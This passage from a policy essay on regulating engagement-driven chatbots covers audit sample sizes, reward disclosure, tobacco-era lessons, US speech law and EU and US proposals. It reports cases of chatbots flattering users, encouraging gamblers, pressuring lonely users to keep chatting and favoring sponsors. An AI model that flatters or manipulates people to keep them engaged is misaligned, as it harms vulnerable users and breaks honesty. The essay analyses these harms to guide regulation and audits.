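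Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. Hostility between supporters of the two parties fell slightly, while reports of bad experiences on the platforms rose. The study shows that moving away from pure engagement ranking doesn't necessarily drive users away. But it covered only desktop computers and didn't rank posts by users' stated preferences, so it can't show what a considered-judgment reward would cost a chatbot company.

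### Blocking a release

Cheng and colleagues suggest that regulators should require behavioral audits before a model is released. The April 2025 update would probably have failed even a small test for flattery. Smaller changes are much harder to detect, because harmful output is rare.

The rise that El and Zou reported, from 1.60% of posts to 1.86%, makes a useful example. Suppose a regulator wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size (80% power), and accepts a 5% chance of reporting a change when there is none (the 5% level). The number of outputs needed from each version is:

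n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.0160 and p₂ is 0.0186. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for a 5% significance level and 80% power. The sum in square brackets is about 0.034 and the squared difference is 0.00000676, so n is about 39,500. The original experiment had 1,024 posts per version, which gave it about a 7% chance of detecting such a rise.

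| Rate of harmful output, old → new version | Outputs needed per version |
|---|---|
| 0.10% → 0.15% | 78,400 |
| 1.60% → 1.86% | 39,500 |
| 1.60% → 3.20% | 1,400 |
| 10% → 15% | 680 |

A test can be small if it covers only situations where harm is likely, as the last row shows. If a chatbot encourages users to keep playing in 10% of conversations where they mention a gambling problem, 680 conversations per version are enough to detect a rise to 15%.

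The calculation assumes that the checker makes no mistakes and that the outputs are independent. If the checker catches only six in ten harmful outputs, the test needs about 66,000 outputs per version instead of 39,500. Several outputs for the same prompt provide less information than outputs for different prompts, because they tend to go wrong together. A large company can generate enough outputs for the test at little cost, but at one minute each, people would need about 1,300 hours to read 79,000 of them, so most of the checking has to be automatic.

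A rule that blocks a release only when a test finds a statistically significant rise would reward companies for running small tests, which rarely detect one. The company should instead have to show that any rise is smaller than a set limit, so that it would fail if it tested too little. If the limit is 0.3 percentage points and both versions really have a rate of 1.6%, the company needs about 27,500 outputs from each to have an 80% chance of passing.

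Developers need to compare each new version with a fixed standard as well as with the previous version. Five updates that each add 0.26 percentage points might each pass a comparison with the version before, but together they would raise the rate from 1.60% to 2.90%. OpenAI's return to its March version had a similar weakness, since that model was better than HH but still flattered people.

### What an outsider could check

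In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people get what they came for. It also says it checks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. In January 2026, OpenAI added that it optimizes answers for what is most helpful. OpenAI doesn't explain in either statement whether return visits or thumbs-up clicks form part of the training reward, or help decide which version to release. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* quotes a memo in which Altman asked for "better use of user signals", which could mean anything from fixing errors to training on approval.

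It is also hard to tell from Anthropic's research which signals went into a particular version of Claude. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, write that human feedback still plays a central role in training chatbots, alongside artificial data based on written principles. They warn that most of this feedback records short-term preferences, but they are describing the industry's methods in general.

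An auditor should therefore see the reward specification, which lists every signal, its weight and the stage of training that used it. It should also list the measures used to choose between finished versions. Meta's researchers published the reward weights in their experiment with heart reactions, so such disclosure is possible. The auditor also needs to know what data produced each signal, because a signal called "helpfulness" could come from a model trained to predict thumbs-up clicks.

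An auditor with access to the reward can check it for problems before training begins. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, training increases sycophancy when flattering answers are overrepresented among those with the highest rewards. Suppose that, before training, a model writes 1,000 answers and 200 of them flatter the user. If 35 of the 100 highest-scoring answers are flattering, when 20 would be proportionate, the reward is likely to make the model more sycophantic. This check doesn't require private conversations, and a company could run it in a day.

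Logs show how a model behaves with real people. Sharma and colleagues used software to summarize and rate 1.5 million conversations, and viewed no user's data without permission. An outside auditor could use the same method if it chose the questions and tested the software's accuracy. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, so finding 680 such conversations by random sampling for a subgroup test would take roughly 204,000 conversations for each version.

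Researchers from outside the company can also study effects that its logs don't capture. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, although the MIT Media Lab stresses that the correlation doesn't prove that heavy use caused these outcomes. The project combined records of ordinary use with a controlled study, which outsiders could not have done without OpenAI's cooperation, and a company can decline to work with researchers whose questions it dislikes.

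### What the tobacco documents revealed

For decades, outsiders could study cigarette advertisements and count smokers, but could not see what the companies knew. In 1963, Brown & Williamson's top lawyer wrote in a memo that the tobacco company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". In April 1994, the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. The memo leaked that year, and lawsuits by Minnesota and others later forced the companies to release millions of pages of documents.

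The documents also established intent, which advertising research could not do. The FTC decided in 1994 that it had too little evidence to bring a case over Joe Camel. Papers from a California lawsuit, made public in 1998, included a 1974 presentation to R.J. Reynolds' directors that called people aged 14 to 24 "tomorrow's cigarette business".

Anyone could see ChatGPT's flattery within hours of the April update, but only insiders could reveal that testers had objected to HH and that its higher return rate had counted in its favor. Some insiders spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries anonymously because they feared losing their jobs. By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. Such cases can make internal records public, but usually years after the decisions they describe.

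Requiring companies to give an auditor the records before each release would be faster, but it could make staff more careful about what they write. Tobacco companies had lawyers supervise sensitive research so that they could claim it was confidential, and AI employees might stop putting their doubts in writing if every message went to a regulator. The requirement should therefore focus on records that a company needs for its own work, such as the reward settings, the test results and the scores of every version it considered releasing. The law should protect employees who report that something is missing from those records.

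## Deciding whom to bind and what the law allows

Each duty has to fall on a company that can carry it out. Only the company that holds a model's training records can give them to an auditor, and that is often not the company whose app people use. A small business can rent a model from a large developer, give it a personality and sell it as a companion, while another company pays to advertise beside the conversation. Any rule also has to withstand legal challenges, which is harder in the United States than in Europe because the US Constitution protects most advertising as speech.

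### Paid advertisements in chatbots

Paid advertisements are the easiest case, because some product laws already cover them. A 2003 European Union directive bans online any tobacco advertising that it bans in print, so a cigarette advertisement under a chatbot's answer would probably be illegal there today. The American ban on broadcast cigarette advertising is less useful, because it covers electronic media under the jurisdiction of the Federal Communications Commission, which probably do not include chatbots.

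OpenAI's 2026 advertising policy goes further than American law by excluding alcohol, tobacco and gambling. But a list of banned products cannot prevent harm that comes from when an advertisement appears. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has lost his rent money on football bets. A ban on gambling advertisements stops bookmakers from reaching him there, but an expensive lender could still advertise to him when he is most likely to borrow. The lender may know only that it bought space beside conversations about money. The chatbot company matched the advertisement to the man's situation, so it should have the duty not to use signs of distress to select advertisements. The lender should be responsible for the loan and for the advertisement's claims.

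An advertisement inside the answer is harder to regulate. An AI company could instruct or train its model to favor a sponsor's product, and users would see no labeled box. OpenAI promises that advertisers do not influence ChatGPT's answers. An auditor could check this by asking the same questions with the sponsorship switched on and off. If the chatbot recommends a sponsor's hotel in 40% of answers with the sponsorship and 25% without it, the sponsorship raises the recommendation rate by 15 percentage points. Both the sponsor that paid for this bias and the AI company that produced it should be liable.

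### The app and the company behind its model

Responsibility for unpaid encouragement is divided differently. Suppose a developer trains a model on thumbs-up clicks, and a separate company builds a companion app on it, with a character who acts hurt when users leave. An auditor tests the app with and without each feature and finds these rates of harmful replies:

| Model | Plain assistant | Needy character |
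|---|---|---|
| Trained without clicks | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| Trained on clicks | 0.6% | 3.0% |

A law that binds only the app company could lower the rate from 3.0% to 0.6% by removing the character, while one that binds only the developer could lower it to 1.0% by removing the click reward. Lowering it to 0.2% requires a law that binds both. The developer would also underestimate the problem if it tested only its own plain assistant, because the rate there is a fifth of what the app's users experience.

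The developer should be responsible for the reward used to train the model, and should tell its business customers which engagement signals it used. The app company should be responsible for the character, memory and notifications, and for testing the finished product. An app company that trains the model further on its own users' clicks should take on the developer's duties too. There are far fewer developers of leading models than app companies, so a regulator with a small staff should start with the developers.

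### The four steps of *Central Hudson*

Congress banned cigarette commercials from television and radio before the Supreme Court had extended free-speech protection to ordinary advertising, which it did in 1976. Four years later, in *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission*, the Court set out how judges should assess a restriction on advertising:

1. The advertisement must concern a lawful activity and must not be misleading. If it fails here, the government can ban it.
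2. The government must have a substantial interest in restricting it.
3. The restriction must directly advance that interest.
4. The restriction must not be more extensive than necessary.

To save energy, New York had banned electric utilities from promoting the use of electricity. The advertisements were lawful, and the Court agreed that saving energy was a substantial interest. The Court also accepted that advertising increases demand, so the ban passed the third step. The ban failed the fourth step because it covered even advertisements for devices that would save energy, and the state had not shown that a narrower rule would be inadequate.

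Later rulings made the third step more demanding. The government must now show that the harm is real and that the restriction will materially reduce it. In 1996 the Court struck down Rhode Island's ban on advertising liquor prices, partly because the state had no good evidence that the ban significantly reduced drinking. In 1999 it ruled that a federal ban on broadcast advertising for private casinos could not be applied where such gambling was legal. The law exempted tribal casinos, among others, so it did little to reduce the promotion of gambling. The Court has been more flexible about the fourth step, which requires a reasonable fit between the restriction and its goal, not the least restrictive rule possible.

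These rulings make it difficult to apply the tobacco evidence in the United States. A comprehensive ban is more likely to reduce consumption, but it keeps truthful information from adults and may fail the fourth step. A partial ban restricts less speech but may fail the third step if it leaves too many channels open.

### Billboards near schools

In *Lorillard Tobacco v. Reilly* (2001), even a rule meant to protect children failed the fourth step. Massachusetts had banned outdoor tobacco advertising within 1,000 feet of schools and playgrounds. Federal law at the time prevented states from regulating cigarette advertising in this way, so the free-speech ruling concerned only cigars and smokeless tobacco. The Court accepted that the advertising influenced young people, but the rule would have left few places to advertise to adults. By the companies' estimate, it would have covered 87% to 91%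 of the land in the state's three largest cities.

The Court also struck down a Massachusetts rule that required advertisements inside nearby shops to hang at least five feet above the floor. It noted that some children are taller than five feet and that shorter children can look up and see the advertisements.

A ban on advertising to known minors in chatbots would have a better chance in court than the Massachusetts billboard rule had, because it would burden adults much less. Everyone who walks past a billboard sees the same advertisement, but a chatbot company can withhold one from a 14-year-old's account and still show it to the child's parents. If the company's age estimates wrongly classify 4% of adults as children, those adults miss some advertisements until they prove their age, whereas the Massachusetts rule would have banned the advertisements across most of Boston. The government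 would still need evidence that the chatbot ban reduces harm.

The Court upheld another part of the Massachusetts rules, which required shops to keep tobacco where customers needed a clerk to reach it. This requirement regulated how shops sold tobacco, not what companies said about it. Rules on training rewards or daily-login bonuses could be defended on similar grounds.

### Is a chatbot's reply protected speech?

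When a chatbot tells a gambler to keep playing, it usually isn't offering to sell anything, so *Central Hudson* probably wouldn't apply. If the reply counts as protected speech, a law against that particular advice would normally face strict scrutiny. The government would have to show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means. California failed that test in 2011, when the Supreme Court struck down its ban on selling violent video games to minors. The Court objected that the state's studies found a correlation between the games and aggression but did not prove causation. A controlled test of an engagement reward would give a legislature better evidence than California had.

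Nobody knows yet whether courts will treat chatbot output this way. The closest guidance comes from a case about feeds, *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court said that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges posts according to its own content standards. The Court expressly did not address feeds that respond only to users' behavior and give them whatever they appear to want. A model trained only to maximize return visits would resemble such a feed. Most chatbots differ because their developers also train them to follow written principles, which a company could argue make the output its own expression.

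In September 2025 a federal appeals court declined, for the time being, to block most of a California law against showing "addictive feeds" to minors without a parent's consent. The court reasoned that whether a feed is expressive depends on how each company's algorithm works, and NetChoice, the technology trade group challenging the law, could not establish this for all its members at once. The court did block a rule about displaying the number of likes on a post, which it considered a restriction based on content. The ruling supports rules on how a system selects material, but it does not settle whether feed laws are constitutional. Individual companies can still bring challenges with evidence about their own algorithms.

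The best-known chatbot ruling came from a trial court in Florida. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had been talking to one of its characters, died by suicide. In May 2025 the judge declined, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, and let product liability claims proceed over defects in the app's design but not over the ideas its characters expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling, and it does not bind other judges.

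A company that defends its content as its own speech may also weaken another legal defense. An American law known as Section 230 protects online services from liability for what other people post. *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) concerned a ten-year-old girl who died after attempting a choking stunt from a video that TikTok's feed recommended. A federal appeals court reasoned that if the recommendation was TikTok's own speech, as *Moody* suggested, Section 230 did not cover it. A chatbot company that claims its model's replies as its own speech would similarly find it hard to argue that they are someone else's and therefore covered by Section 230.

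The wording of a restriction could therefore decide its fate:

| Rule | Probable treatment in an American court |
|---|---|
| No gambling advertisements to known minors | The *Central Hudson* test |
| No replies that praise gambling | Strict scrutiny, if replies are speech |
| No notifications unless the user turns them on | A milder test, if the rule applies whatever the message says |
| No training on return visits | Undecided |

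An AI developer could argue that the last rule, a ban on training with clicks, is like a Vermont law that the Supreme Court struck down in 2011, because it also restricts the use of information to create speech. The Vermont law stopped drug companies from using pharmacy records to market their products. But it singled out drug marketers and their message. A training rule that applied to every large developer, whatever its model's output, should be easier to defend.

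### Europe's proposed Digital Fairness Act

European law, by contrast, already bans unfair commercial practices in general, under a 2005 directive. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on November 11, would replace that directive. In the accompanying memorandum, the Commission explains that the existing rules predate the attention economy and in-app purchases. The new law would apply directly in all 27 member states and to any business that targets consumers there, wherever the business is based. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on the proposal. The new rules would apply only 12 months after the law entered into force.

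Several articles could reach chatbots:

| Article | Proposed rule | Possible use against a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Continuing to use a service counts as a commercial decision | Pressure to keep chatting can be unfair even if the user pays nothing |
| 10 | No interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate | A false "message waiting" alert from a character |
| 12 | No profiling-based advertisements to known minors, or using sensitive data | Advertisements chosen from a user's health worries |
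| 17 | An off switch for features that encourage compulsive use | Turning off a simulated relationship |
| 29 | No design that undermines these duties | Hiding the off switch |

The rule on continued use may prove the most important for AI companions. Consumer law has mostly dealt with purchases, and a lonely user who stays for another hour may buy nothing. Under Article 3, that hour alone would allow a consumer authority to examine how the companion persuaded the user to stay. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) describes the rule as a clarification of how lawyers already read the 2005 directive.

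Article 10 also lists ten designs that would be illegal in all circumstances. According to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), they include fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. A companion that begs a user three times not to delete the app comes very close to making such repeated attempts. But a court would have to decide whether the character's words are part of the "interface" or just conversation. Lawmakers could prevent years of argument by settling this in the text. The Commission could later add designs to the list without another law, which would help with tactics that nobody has invented yet.

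The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for large cross-border violations, under what Benton (2026), in *EU plans crackdown on unfair online practices*, calls a separate enforcement reform. The maximum fine available to national authorities would have to be at least 4% of the company's turnover in the countries affected. If a company earns €10 billion worldwide and €1 billion in those countries, the Commission could fine it up to €600 million, while a country that set its maximum at 4% could impose no more than €40 million. The effect of these fines would depend on enforcement, and Kitson (2026), in *EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off*, reports that lawmakers and consumer advocates already accuse the Commission of failing to enforce its existing digital rules.

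### An off switch that few people may use

According to Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 17 would require services to let users turn off features that are designed to encourage compulsive use, or that can reasonably be foreseen to do so. These features include autoplay, endless scrolling, rewards for daily streaks and certain interactions with AI. *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (东方财富网, 2026), a Chinese news report on a leaked draft, describes the AI systems covered as those that simulate personal relationships to prolong use.

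The Commission considered requiring companies to switch such features off for everyone by default, but rejected this partly because it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal, of the campaign group European Digital Rights, argues that the chosen version leaves users to protect themselves from designs that companies have tested on them. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design preferred that users opt in. People who answer such consultations are not typical consumers, but the low rate of confirmed opt-outs in the Australian betting experiment supports the criticism.

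Suppose an app's simulated-relationship feature produces 10,000 harmful replies a month, spread evenly among users. If the feature is on by default and 10% of users turn it off, 9,000 remain. If it is off by default and 30% turn it on, 3,000 remain. The people most attached to their companions would be among the most likely to have it on in either case, so the true totals would probably be higher.

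An off switch also works better for some features than for others. A company can turn off autoplay with a line of code, but flattery that a model learned in training is part of how it writes. To let users turn it off, the company would have to keep a second model trained without the engagement reward and move them to it. Lawmakers who want Article 17 to cover more than a chatbot's settings should say so in the text. Otherwise a company could offer a button that removes the character's name and picture without changing its behavior.

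Domínguez de Olazábal also warns that a company might defend a manipulative feature by arguing that anyone who disliked it could have switched it off. That defense should fail, since Article 10 would ban manipulation whether or not users can avoid it.

### What the profiling article leaves out

Article 12 would ban advertisements based on profiling when a business knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor. It would also ban profiling that uses sensitive data, which under European privacy law includes data about health, religion and sexual orientation. Online platforms already have similar duties, so the article would mainly extend them to other businesses, probably including many chatbot providers.

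The Commission's impact assessment had favored a broader rule against personalized advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out that this rule does not appear in Article 12. If the man who lost his rent money told the chatbot only about the lost rent, Article 12 would probably not protect him, because being short of money is not on the list of sensitive data. A diagnosed gambling addiction would be health data, so the chatbot company could not use it to select advertisements if he mentioned it.

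Article 5 might still protect him. It recognizes that a consumer can be vulnerable because of "any specific misfortune or circumstance" serious enough to impair judgment, and Sibony and colleagues welcome this move away from fixed categories such as age and disability. But an authority would have to prove that this advertisement was unfair to people in this man's position. That takes time, and a chatbot can match millions of people with advertisements in a day. Restoring the omitted ban would be simpler, provided the text listed some examples, such as using signs of debt, grief or loneliness to time an offer.

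The "reasonable certainty" standard has a weakness too. Businesses would not have to collect more data to find out whether a consumer is a minor, which protects privacy. But a company that never estimates its users' ages would then have fewer duties than one that does.

### The proposed EU KIDS Act

The Commission left most questions about age to the EU KIDS Act, which it had proposed on September 17. The Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* aims to protect minors from risky digital services and AI systems. The act would also limit 13- and 14-year-olds to an hour of social media a day, according to *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s* (Stanciuc, 2026). These two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their binding provisions, according to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026).

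The act would not ban chatbots for minors. Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, as saying that chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to them. *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) explains that Article 14 would prohibit simulated relationships "likely to create emotional dependencies". The article would cover general-purpose chatbots as well as companions, closing the gap left by a rule for companion apps alone. Social networks and games could not activate a built-in chatbot automatically or display it prominently to minors.

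Roeingh mainly objects that companies would have to predict dependency, which may develop over months from messages that each look harmless. For example, a message from an AI companion telling a child "I missed you yesterday" is not obviously wrong. The wording would be easier to apply if the Commission also named specific behavior, such as discouraging a child from seeing friends, and required companies to follow a sample of young users for several months.

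Article 14 doesn't address how companies train their models either, although Roeingh notes that training can produce the agreeable, empathetic manner that makes a chatbot feel like a friend. A company could meet the duty by removing affectionate characters while still training on teenagers' approval. For anyone concerned with engagement rewards, this is the proposal's most serious gap, and one sentence about training signals would do much to close it.

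The act would also stop chatbots from reusing what a minor said in earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. Without that exception, a chatbot could miss a warning sign because it had no record of the suicidal thoughts a child described the day before. Limiting memory would make it harder for a chatbot to single out receptive children, but rewarding it for engagement would still be unsafe, because its behavior could get worse with all users.

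Small companies would be exempt from monitoring their chatbots after release. The EU normally counts a business with fewer than 50 employees as small, so a company with 30 employees could be exempt even if its companion app had a million users. An exemption based on the number of young users would make more sense.

### American bills and the case against them

Members of Congress have proposed some of the same protections, in bills that mostly concern minors:

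| Measure | Status | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| New York and California companion chatbot laws | In force | Notices and safety duties |
| Youth AI Privacy Act | Introduced in March 2026 | No targeted advertising to minors, or features designed for compulsive use |
| CHATBOT Act | Introduced in April 2026 | Parental controls |
| SAFE KIDS Act | Bill text from June 2026 | Safety by design, independent audits, no child-targeted advertising |
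| EU KIDS Act | Proposed in September 2026 | No simulated relationships likely to make minors dependent |
| Digital Fairness Act | Proposed in November 2026 | Off switch, limits on manipulation and profiling |

If auditors could see the reward settings, the independent audits in the U.S. Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026) would make it the most useful of the American bills for checking a training reward. The Youth AI Privacy Act has stronger enforcement, because state attorneys general and parents could sue as well as the Federal Trade Commission, according to the summary in congress.wiki's *Youth AI Privacy Act*. The summary also warns that ambiguous definitions would create legal uncertainty. The CHATBOT Act has sponsors from both parties, and eWeek's *CHATBOT Act Would Force AI Vendors to Build Parental Controls* mentions a separate bill restricting children's access to chatbots that passed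 a Senate committee 22 to 0. Parental controls fit the constitutional cases well because they leave the choice to the family, but they don't help children whose parents never open the settings, or adults.

ITIF, the Washington think tank that opposes break reminders, also objects to age checks, the comparison with addiction and advertising bans. Age checks do reduce adults' privacy somewhat. The Supreme Court upheld a Texas age-check law in 2025, but that law applied to pornographic websites, which carry material that minors have no right to see. Most of what a chatbot writes is lawful for a 15-year-old to read, so a state that required identification for every chatbot would have a weaker legal case than Texas had.

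The comparison with addiction causes legal trouble mainly when lawmakers write it into a definition. If a law restricts features that cause "compulsive use", expert witnesses will probably argue at length about whether a teenager who chats for four hours is ill or just enjoys it. A ban on daily-login rewards avoids that argument, because an inspector can open the app and see whether it offers them.

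Opponents of advertising bans are right that advertisements pay for free access, and that a total ban could leave poorer users with worse chatbots or none. A narrower rule would do much less harm to access. The law could let a chatbot show a 40-year-old an advertisement for running shoes beside a question about marathons, but forbid it to use that person's loneliness or debts to choose advertisements.

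Lawmakers could also borrow the product recall. A regulator would let companies release new models freely, but could order them to withdraw a version that exceeded a set rate of harmful replies. OpenAI restored ChatGPT's earlier version in about a day in 2025, so recalling a hosted chatbot is technically easy. A recall would do less for models that people have already downloaded. Because it would come after users had been exposed, it could supplement testing before release but not replace it. The order should depend on test results, not on officials' dislike of what a chatbot says, because that is fairer and an American court would be more likely to uphold it. It should let users keep their saved conversations, since people attached to a companion may take its sudden disappearance badly.
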